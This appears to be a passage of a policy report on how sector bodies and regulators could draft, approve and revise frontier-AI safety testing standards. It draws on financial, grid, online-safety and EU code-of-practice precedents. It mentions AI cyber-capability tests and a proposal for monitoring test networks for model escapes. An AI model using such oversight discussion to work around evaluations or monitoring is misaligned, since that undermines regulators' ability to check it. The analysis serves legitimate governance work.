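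The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel advises a regulator rather than a standards body. An act of 2000 required the financial regulator to maintain separate panels for consumers and practitioners, and to consider their views. The regulator appoints the Consumer Panel's members, but the Treasury must approve the chair. The panel spent years arguing that financial firms should owe their customers a duty of care. In 2022 the regulator, by then the Financial Conduct Authority, adopted a Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers but did not give those customers a new right to sue. The panel was not solely responsible for this change, since other campaigners had also wanted a duty of care and Parliament had ordered a consultation on the idea. The panel's campaign also took far longer than a generation of AI models lasts.

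Civil society has had a small part in AI standards so far. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, studied the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. Its report *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that 55% of the members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. On a fifteen-seat body, those shares would give industry about eight seats and civil society one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already described in *Inclusive AI Governance* (2023) how the time, money and technical knowledge required keep civil society groups out of standards work. Neither report shows that more civil society members would have produced better standards.

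Britain has a newer forum, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT. It aims to build trust in AI and support economic growth through responsible adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In 2025, the government had planned for such a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession for people who check AI systems, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. The consortium could therefore help define who counts as a qualified outside tester, but it is not an obvious choice to write the tests they would use.

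### Appointments and conflicts of interest

Companies that set up a standards body can choose its public members as well as their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and have considered candidates for its chair, chief executive and scientific advisers, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. One possible adviser is Paul Christiano, who advises America's public AI institute and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He may be an excellent choice, but his roles show how hard it is to find an expert with no ties in such a small field.

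A regulator could make the appointments instead, with consumer groups and scientific academies nominating candidates. This works only if the regulator is independent. Austin argues that the US administration favours acceleration and may be using the threat of enforcement to make companies comply. Sharing appointments among a regulator, a legislature and a scientific academy would leave each with less power.

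A good initial balance between public and industry members may not last. At the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, public governors must outnumber industry governors. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from public priorities. Checking for conflicts every year would help, as would barring public members from joining a developer soon after they leave.

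Practitioners need different rules, because a ban on financial interests would exclude almost all of them. They could still vote on general clauses, as long as they disclosed their interests and stayed out of decisions about particular companies. A case from the boiler industry shows why they should stay out of those decisions. In 1971 an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a boiler safety device, sat on a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question about a type of device that a new rival was selling. The chairman then wrote a reply that cast doubt on the device's safety, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. An AI body could face a similar problem whenever someone asked whether a rival's unusual test met the standard.

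### Access to confidential evidence

Drafters need to see how real models perform, and developers can usually refuse to show them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access to models release by release, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic recently decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. Nguyen and colleagues would put a developer's funding and its access commitments, including access to models it uses only internally, in one multi-year agreement so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw either.

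A body that holds secrets from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend three tiers of disclosure: ratings that anyone can read, findings that stay between the body and the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. These tiers are sensible for security, but they could leave consumer members voting on a release limit without seeing the evidence for it. At least some consumer members should have security clearance, and every voting member should see the same evidence on any clause they vote on.

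Developers would also worry about giving secrets to rivals. The body's own staff could collect the results and give the members only totals, such as the number of models that had passed a task, but with so few developers, even totals reveal a lot. If three companies each submitted one model and only one passed, its developer would know that both rivals' models had failed.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, with each promising not to keep the other's data, according to Fladgate. Such tests could reveal weak safeguards in released models, but not what happened inside a company before release.

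### Who pays

Nguyen and colleagues want separate bodies to write specifications, build shared testing tools and evaluate models. They would keep AI companies' money from influencing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for the testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and lend staff to build them. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies for ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

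The main objection is that neutral money is scarce. NIST is an obvious home for publicly funded standards, but Congress gave it $1.157 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, almost a quarter less than the Biden administration's request of about $1.5 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*. Congress also earmarked over 25% of the money it provided for particular purposes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes a foundation that could raise outside money quickly for NIST's AI work. It presents private investment as one of the model's attractions, but the rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose would prevent AI companies' donations from paying for specifications.

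The objection is weaker for drafting than for testing. If the fifteen members each received $50,000 a year for part-time work and ten technical staff cost $400,000 each, the total would be $4.75 million, about 0.4% of what Congress gave NIST. Trying out a draft costs far more, since a single model's runs on the eight simulated networks could cost almost $12 million. So public money could cover the drafting while the developers paid for most of the trials.

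This division is imperfect because developers that pay for the testing tools can influence which dangers anyone is able to measure, and drafters will find it easiest to write standards about those dangers. Some neutral funding should therefore go to trials that the developers have not chosen.

A compulsory levy on AI companies is another option. The Financial Conduct Authority charges fees to the firms it regulates, so the industry pays for the Consumer Panel that criticises it. Because the firms can't withhold the fees when they dislike the panel's advice, funding the panel gives them little control over it. A strict reading of the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues would rule out a levy because the money still comes from AI companies, but that seems too strict. Charitable money isn't always more independent of those companies, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of shares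 in OpenAI. The main drawback of a levy is that it needs legislation.

Voluntary payments from developers are riskier. Under a bill Anthropic has drafted for Congress, developers could end up paying the salaries of the evaluators who decide whether a model is dangerous enough to stop, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Whether that compromised the evaluators would depend largely on who set the salaries and who could stop paying them.

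### Competition law

A drafting body with practitioner members brings rivals together to agree on how they will test and release their products, and such agreements can break competition law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Lawfare explains, for most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. These can include agreements to limit output.

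The antitrust risk varies from clause to clause. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. They meant technical details such as attack signatures, not prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that discussions of model vulnerabilities and incidents can resemble this kind of sharing, while discussions of technical standards, deployment conditions and release timing are more likely to raise concerns. Practitioners could probably describe a failed safeguard to one another quite safely, but a vote among rivals on which test result should forbid release is riskier. This is another reason for the regulator to set that limit itself, because developers that obey a public rule have not agreed with one another to hold back their products.

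In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities and to coordinate on safety standards. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defense bill.

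FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, objected that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry to protect their position, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed that a small group of companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

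Ferguson's argument is strongest against a body that only the largest developers control, since its members could write requirements that newcomers can't afford. It is weaker against a body where those developers hold a minority of the votes and the regulator can reject a draft. The argument also does not show that leaving safety cooperation unregulated is harmless.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many thought agency guidance would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns within existing law. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, and pointed to a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive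 bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

The agencies may soon give clearer advice. They are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A sector body could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently expects to challenge a proposed arrangement. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September approves regular meetings to set safety standards, and Austin calls it "a soft antitrust waiver". But neither guidance nor an accord stops private plaintiffs from suing. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

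American law already gives the drafting body itself some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures partial shelter only, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes. Congress extended the Act to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. Courts can no longer automatically condemn a qualifying organisation's standards work, and if the organisation notifies the antitrust agencies, it is liable only for actual damages instead of three times that amount. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a route of appeal.

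Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a standards agreement will not normally restrict competition if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A body with fixed seats doesn't obviously meet the first condition. It could come closer by publishing its drafts, taking comments from any developer and letting those without a seat attend its technical meetings.

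## How a draft standard gains legal force and is revised

Publishing drafts and taking comments helps a drafting body stay within competition law. But developers can ignore the finished standard unless a law attaches a consequence to it, such as a fine for breaking it or a legal defence for following it.

A cyber-testing standard would pass through much the same stages under any such law. A statute or a regulator gives the sector body a mandate that sets out what to draft and perhaps a deadline. The body drafts the standard, consults on it and adopts it. The regulator then recognises the text, rejects it or sends it back. A recognised standard usually takes effect after a transition period, and developers can challenge it in court. Revising or withdrawing the standard means repeating most of these steps.

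Regulators' powers at each stage differ a good deal between four existing arrangements, two of them American, one Australian and one British.

### Brokers' rules in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and can fine or expel those that break them. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must join. FINRA's staff draft a rule, often with advice from industry committees, and its board decides whether to file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator.

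According to FINRA's *Rulemaking Process*, the SEC publishes the filing, generally takes comments for 21 days, and has up to 240 days from publication to approve or disapprove the rule. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities statute, even if it would have written a different one. It must open formal proceedings before it can disapprove. If it misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

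The SEC often uses most of the time it is allowed for reviewing a proposed rule. In 2024 it extended its review of a plan to cut the reporting deadline for bond trades from fifteen minutes to one, and approved the plan about eight months after publication. FINRA filed proposed changes to its rules on private share sales on 22 January 2026, and the SEC opened proceedings on them three months later, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026).

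Fee changes, interpretations of existing rules and changes that FINRA considers uncontroversial can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC (2008) widened the range of rules that qualify. The SEC has 60 days to suspend such a rule, and if it does, it opens proceedings. Until 2010 it could instead cancel the rule within that period, but the Dodd-Frank Act ended this power, as the SEC has explained.

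The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking. It rarely does so, but this power lets it start a rule itself or take over the drafting from FINRA. A firm that objects to a rule can challenge the SEC's approval in a federal appeals court.

A recent rule on supervising brokers from home shows how long an ordinary filing can take. FINRA filed it in March 2023, the SEC approved it that November, and it took effect in June 2024, 14 months after the filing. FINRA had filed and withdrawn an earlier version, so the whole process took almost two years.

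### Reliability standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that drafts binding standards for power companies. Anyone can ask it for a new standard. A committee decides whether to accept the request and posts it for 30 days of comment. A drafting team then writes the text. The draft needs approval from a ballot pool drawn from ten segments, which include large and small electricity users, and then from NERC's board. After both approve it, the draft goes to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

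FERC can approve the standard or send it back to NERC, but it can't rewrite it, and by statute it must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can also order NERC to draft a standard on a particular subject by a set deadline. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day.

In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard on detecting intruders inside power companies' computer networks. NERC filed the standard 17 months later, in June 2024 (NERC 2025). FERC took another year to approve it, and power companies do not have to comply until 2028 at the earliest. A standard on computer models of generators took longer to draft, with about two years between the order and the filing in November 2025 (FERC 2026).

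FERC can approve a standard and order improvements to it at the same time. FERC (2024) gave NERC nine months to strengthen a standard on protecting power plants from cold weather, and noted that the industry had known of the need since at least 2011.

NERC has tried to speed up its procedures. Its members first rejected a package of changes, with 37.7% in favour, and then approved a revised one with over 97%. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) found no significant reduction in total drafting time. Shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects combined. One change may have backfired, because the committee chose the slower form of consultation for 83% of the requests that qualified for the quicker one, up from about 19% before the reforms. The evaluation covered only about a year, less time than most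 projects take, so it could have missed later gains.

Slow procedures can also drive away the people they are meant to include. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that the pool of eligible voters shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and that the two segments for electricity users chronically lacked members. Reserving votes for consumers on an AI standards body would achieve little if consumers didn't have time to use them.

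In 2024 NERC's board twice used a special procedure to finish standards that FERC had ordered but the usual ballots had failed to produce. It had held this power for over a decade without using it. The first case concerned keeping wind and solar plants connected during disturbances. The board invoked the procedure in August and adopted a revised standard in October.

NERC has since had to deal with AI data centres, which can suddenly disconnect from the grid and destabilise it. It had already planned to file its first standards for them by the end of 2026. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that date compulsory, on the grounds that the risks required more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could offer. NERC had authorised the project in March, so it has about nine and a half months to draft the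 standards, just over half the time it took to draft the one on intruders. FERC's review will take additional time.

### Online safety codes in Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry writes the first draft. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asks trade associations for codes on illegal or age-restricted material. The associations consult the public and submit their drafts, and the Commissioner decides whether each provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it does, she can register it, and it then binds every company in that part of the industry, including non-members.

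The Commissioner cannot amend a code herself, but she can ask for changes and refuse to register a code without them. She may write a standard of her own only if a code falls short. eSafety announced in 2023 that it had refused two of the first eight codes, one for apps, websites and file storage and the other for messaging, dating and online games, and the Commissioner wrote the replacements. She also held back a third code, for search engines, because Google and Microsoft had begun to add generative AI to search while the industry was drafting the code. A revised version followed within months.

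The regulator's own standards are easier to enforce than industry codes. A company that breaks a standard can face a civil penalty straight away, as eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content* explains, whereas a company that breaks a code generally has to ignore a formal direction first. But Parliament can strike down a standard and not a code, according to eSafety. It is odd that rules written by industry get less democratic scrutiny than rules written by a public official. An AI law could correct this by letting Parliament reject codes too.

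The first codes took 27 months. eSafety, the regulator, set out what it wanted in September 2021, according to its *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, and five codes took effect in December 2023, according to its *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. The two replacement standards took a year longer. The second round was a little faster, at 20 months. eSafety requested codes protecting children from pornography and other harmful material in July 2024. It later announced that it had registered three of the nine drafts and sought stronger commitments on the others. The last six took effect in March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

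The threat that the regulator will write its own standard gives industry a reason to write an adequate code. This threat works only if the regulator can write a good standard, and a standard for hacking tests would require staff who understand those tests.

### Money-laundering guidance in the UK

British banks must take steps to stop customers from laundering money, but the regulations leave much of the detail open. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), made up of financial trade associations, writes guidance to fill in that detail. It consults on a draft, gets its board's approval, and asks the Treasury for ministerial approval.

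Approved guidance doesn't bind firms. But a court deciding whether a bank committed an offence under the regulations, or a supervisor considering a penalty, must take into account whether the bank followed the guidance. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the court still has to decide what following the guidance proves. A bank may also use a different method if it can defend that choice.

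The Treasury can withhold approval, but it doesn't rewrite the text and has no formal power to make the group start a draft. But the government can change the regulations and supervisors can issue their own guidance, so the state can take over the work without dismissing the trade associations.

Approval times vary widely. JMLSG published revisions on 11 July 2025 and had approval by 27 August, according to its news page. Its *Ministerial approval of Guidance* (2025) lists the changes, which covered a handful of paragraphs. But a passage on digital identification that JMLSG's board approved in July 2023 took about 21 months to get Treasury approval, which came in spring 2025, according to Comsure's *HM Treasury has now formally approved the outstanding JMLSG Guidance* (2025). Changes published in February 2026 were still awaiting approval at the end of March, according to Ropes & Gray's *Revisions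 to JMLSG Guidance* (2026). Banks can use text that is awaiting approval, but they can't rely on its full legal effect.

A 2026 change in the law allows a rough comparison of the steering group's speed with that of a public drafter, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which supervises some other businesses. HMRC had updated its guidance by 14 July to reflect changes in force from 30 June, according to BVRLA's *HMRC updates AML guidance* (2026). The steering group took comments until 29 June (JMLSG, 2026), and A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026) reported the group's final text on 3 September. The trade bodies therefore finished about seven weeks after HMRC, and ministerial approval was a further step.

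### What each regulator can do

| | FINRA rules | NERC standards | Australian codes | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator amend the text? | Yes, through its own rulemaking | No | No, but it can ask for changes | No |
| Can it reject the text? | Yes | Yes, by sending it back | Yes | Yes |
| Can it start a standard? | Yes | Yes, by ordering NERC to draft one | Yes, by requesting a code | Only informally |
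| Can it take drafting back? | Yes | No | Yes, if a code falls short | Yes, through supervisors' own guidance |
| Measured example | 14 months from filing to force | 29 months from order to approval | 20 months from request to force | 21 months from board to Treasury approval |

The times cover different stages, so they don't show which route is fastest. The FINRA figure, for example, excludes drafting.

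For frontier AI, the Australian fallback and FERC's power to set deadlines would work well together. The regulator could tell a sector body to produce a cyber test by a certain date and write one itself if the body failed. The SEC's deadline is riskier to copy. It stops a regulator from delaying a draft indefinitely, but a regulator without the staff to review a weak test would approve it by doing nothing. It would be safer to let the draft lapse unless the regulator approved it, and to make the regulator publish its reasons for any delay.

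### Limits in American law

American courts have long been wary of laws that let some businesses make rules for others. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which trade associations drafted codes of fair competition for the President to approve, partly because Congress had given him almost no guidance on what to approve. A year later it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. But in 1940 it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

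Under these cases, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever fills in the details, and a public authority must control any private body that helps.

The Supreme Court applied both in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidises phone and internet services with a charge on telecoms companies. A private non-profit company's quarterly cost estimates largely determine the charge. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and that the company only advised the FCC, which made the final decision. The charge took effect automatically if the FCC did nothing for 14 days, but the majority still thought the FCC was in control. The dissenters objected mainly that Congress had set no limit on how much the FCC could raise.

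Whether a private body can lawfully write safety rules may depend on whether the regulator can amend them, as a dispute over horse racing shows. Congress let a private authority write safety rules for racing and required the FTC to approve any rule consistent with the statute. An appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them, and other courts then upheld the rulemaking arrangement. The courts disagreed about the authority's power to enforce the rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

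FINRA has also faced a legal challenge over enforcement. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official reviewed the case. The court did not question FINRA's power to draft rules. In June 2025 FINRA filed a rule, effective immediately, that delayed certain expulsions and other actions (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2025).

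An American sector body for frontier AI would therefore be fairly secure legally if Congress wrote the principle and the regulator could change any clause of a standard before it took effect. The body could recommend that a model stay off the market, but the regulator should make that decision. Copying the NERC model would be a little riskier because FERC cannot rewrite a standard, although it can order a new one.

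A regulator can avoid most of these problems by adopting a private standard as part of its own rules. But a federal rule can adopt only a particular edition. If the sector body replaced its forty hacking tasks, the rule would still refer to the old ones until the regulator changed it, normally after another round of notice and comment.

### Limits in EU law

In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's leading case on delegation, the Court of Justice held that the European Coal and Steel Community's executive could not give wide discretion to private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme. The executive could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check. In 2014 the Court was more lenient about an EU agency's power to ban short selling in emergencies, partly because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the decisions. But that agency was a public body, so the ruling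 gives less support for delegating to a private one.

Under *Meroni*, the technical clauses of a cyber-testing standard would be easier to delegate than those on acceptable risk, which involve far more discretion.

Courts can interpret a standard even if a private body drafted it. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, was part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. In 2024 the Court reasoned from that ruling that the public had a strong interest in reading such standards, and it ordered the Commission to give two campaign groups access to four of them, mostly on toy safety, which standards bodies had been selling.

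Free access is awkward for AI tests because developers can train their models on published tasks. A sector body could publish its methods, scoring and a few sample tasks but keep the real tasks secret. There is some support for this in a 2022 case about cigarettes, where the Court accepted that unpublished measurement standards could bind manufacturers that had access to them, though not the general public. But binding AI developers in this way would mean giving them the tasks, which they could then train on. It is probably better to make the published method binding and have an outside tester hold the tasks, though no EU court has yet ruled on that arrangement.

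### How quickly a test goes out of date

One common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. If this time doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 512 (nine doublings) over a 36-month revision cycle, and by a factor of about 2.8 (one and a half doublings) over a six-month cycle.

Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person two hours, and the sector body's test is to break into a simulated network, which would take a specialist sixteen hours. With task length doubling every four months, new models would be able to break in after a year. If the body's procedures took 36 months, new models could by then do tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work, and every one of them would probably be able to break into the network on the day the test became law. At the same rate, task length would increase 32-fold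 in the 20 months that Australia's second codes took, and about 150-fold in the 29 months that NERC's network standard took.

These numbers are rough. METR, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though faster for the newest models. At the seven-month rate, the length would grow roughly 35-fold in 36 months, not 512-fold. The usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and the length it can complete reliably is much shorter. The test tasks are mostly in software and have clear answers, unlike a lot of real work. Few of them are very long, so estimates for the strongest models are uncertain.

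Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model might take over a hospital network with a quick trick, or fail at a harmless week-long job. Some clauses go out of date much more slowly than others. A duty to record every attempt in a fixed format might still work after nine doublings, while the choice of tasks might be outdated within three. It makes sense to put the tasks in an annex that the body can replace twice a year, and to revise the rest of the standard less often.

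### Ways to revise faster, and what they cost

Shortening the comment period would do little to reduce the delay. Cutting it from 45 days to 21 would take 24 days off a 29-month process, less than 3%, while volunteers and consumer groups would lose half their time to respond. Drafting, repeated votes and the regulator's review cause more of the delay.

Deciding which projects deserve attention may save more time. NERC has begun a broader reform, with proposals twice a year and quicker routes for urgent projects (MRO, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, 2026). To prepare for this, it stopped work in August 2026 on twelve projects of low or medium priority, one dating from 2017 (Mali, *Reliability Compliance Update*, 2026). NERC may resume them later. The reform would also replace the large ballot pools with a body of about 24 people. Curry's *How Will the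 Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports power companies' worries that faster drafting will produce standards that need fixing later and leave individual companies with less say.

An expiry date forces the drafters to revisit a standard. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes a temporary FINRA rule change on deadlines and other procedures that took effect on filing. FINRA made the change because of the pandemic and then extended it repeatedly, which shows how a temporary rule can last without the full consultation a permanent one would get. A sector body could allow only one extension without consultation. Expiry is less dangerous under a principles-based regulator because the duty to test adequately would remain. Without a current standard, a developer would have to defend its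 own test, which would give it a good reason to help finish the new version.

Interim standards can apply while the full process runs. In spring 2026, NERC prepared an alert on data centres, asking power companies to take certain steps until binding standards were ready. NERC (2026) shared the draft with a technical committee, trade groups and FERC over about a week in April. This was quick but left out the wider public, and the alert could not bind the data centres because NERC had not yet registered them. In AI, an interim standard could rest directly on the developer's existing duty. For example, the regulator could announce that for the next six months it would not consider a test adequate unless a second team watched the test network for escapes. It would take comments during those six months instead of beforehand.

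Emergency powers are the fastest option and leave the least room for objections. In 2023, NERC's board gained a further power to order a standard on its own initiative when a risk is urgent. It must give notice, take comments and explain its decision in writing. By May 2025 it had never used the power. An AI regulator's emergency order might lapse after 90 days unless the regulator had begun a normal consultation by then. Without such a limit, the regulator could bypass the sector body whenever the two disagreed.

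Ordinary updates could follow the model of FINRA's fast filings. The sector body could make a test harder immediately by adding new tasks, and the regulator would have 60 days to suspend the change. Making a test easier would first require full consultation and approval. This difference seems justified if an overly lax test does more harm than an overly strict one. However, large developers could use immediate changes to impose costs on smaller rivals, so any developer should be able to ask for a suspension.

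In principle, the body could revise the task annex every six months, with three months to choose and try out new tasks, one month for comments, one for revisions and one for the regulator's review. But with 149 attempts at each simulated network, two rounds of trials a year could cost almost $24 million for a single model. The public members would also have to study a new draft every six months, which few could do unpaid.

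Each revision needs a rule for models already in use. If a model passes a test in May and the body replaces that test in June, the developer should not have to withdraw the model immediately. But letting the developer rely on the old result indefinitely would defeat the purpose of updating the test. The regulator could allow a few months to run the new test, and less time if the revision responded to an attack that had already happened.

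## Europe's code of practice as a test of shared drafting

The EU already regulates frontier AI in roughly this way. Its AI Act sets broad duties for the developers of the most capable models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. After taking comments from developers, academics and civil society, thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that fills in some of the detail. The code dates from July 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is much more evidence about the drafting than about the results.

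### Broad duties without a test

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with systemic risk, broadly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

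The Act doesn't say which tasks testers should set or how many attempts they should make. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out that this leaves developers unsure whether they comply and regulators unsure whether developers' practices are adequate.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that general-purpose AI was added to the bill late, which left the duties underspecified, and that formal standard-setting was too slow for the Act's timetable. Legislators instead opted for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. Australia's online safety law contains a similar provision.

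### Who held the pen

The AI Office began with a public consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It then appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Markus Anderljung, co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* and *From Principles to Rules*, was a vice-chair of another.

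Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. According to a closing message to participants published by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, the process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders and 18 meetings, and produced over 1,600 responses to three drafts. That is about 530 responses per draft, or 41 for each of the thirteen experts. The experts could have read them all, but a single response might comment on dozens of measures.

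Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In the working groups, participants could speak, ask the chairs questions and answer interactive polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. If 250 people share a two-hour meeting equally, each has less than half a minute to speak, so a small workshop is far more valuable to a participant than a place in the main group.

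Participants had no vote. The chairs read their comments and decided what to write. This avoided the blocking minorities and packed meetings that can trouble a voting body, but it also meant a consumer group could not stop a clause it thought dangerous. The AI Office chose the chairs, organised the process and later assessed the result, so the drafting was only partly independent of the regulator.

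The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the original date of 2 May given in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). The process took a little over nine months from the opening meeting, about half the 17 months that America's grid standards body took to draft its standard on network intruders.

### Outside testing, from first draft to final text

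The requirement for outside testers changed over time. The Act's main text doesn't expressly require them. Under an explanatory recital, testing may be internal or independent, as appropriate.

The first draft of the code called for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards, but left open much of how this would work. By the third draft, outside assessment had become a separate commitment. Developers would have to obtain it before releasing a model, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. They would also have to help independent researchers study the model after release.

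The final code moved the requirement for outside testing before release into an appendix and narrowed the outsiders' job from assessing the risk to running the evaluations. The requirement has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also do without outside testers if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

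It is hard to tell who caused these changes, because the drafts do not attribute them to particular participants. Google and Meta complained in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act, and outside testing was an obvious target. Some safety researchers wanted strong outside testing, and the final text looks like a compromise between the two sides. However, the exception for developers that search for a qualified tester and fail to find one may reflect how few exist.

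The requirement now seems to be more binding than its place in a voluntary appendix suggests. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission holds to that reading, the experts who drafted the code have in effect helped define a legal duty that applies even to companies that never signed the code.

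### How precise the code is

The drafts became simpler over time. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has ten. The drafters merged some commitments and moved others into appendices, so the lower number doesn't prove that the code became weaker. But the third draft also dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to show how to measure compliance, and this made compliance harder for outsiders to check.

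The table compares the final code with the hypothetical cyber-testing standard.

| Question | Hypothetical standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Forty named tasks | The developer chooses, using rigorous, state-of-the-art methods |
| How many attempts? | Fifty at each task | No number |
| Who tests? | Outsiders run at least half of the attempts | Outsiders test before release, with two exceptions |
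| Which result forbids release? | Taking over any network in more than 5% of attempts | The developer defines and justifies its own risk levels |
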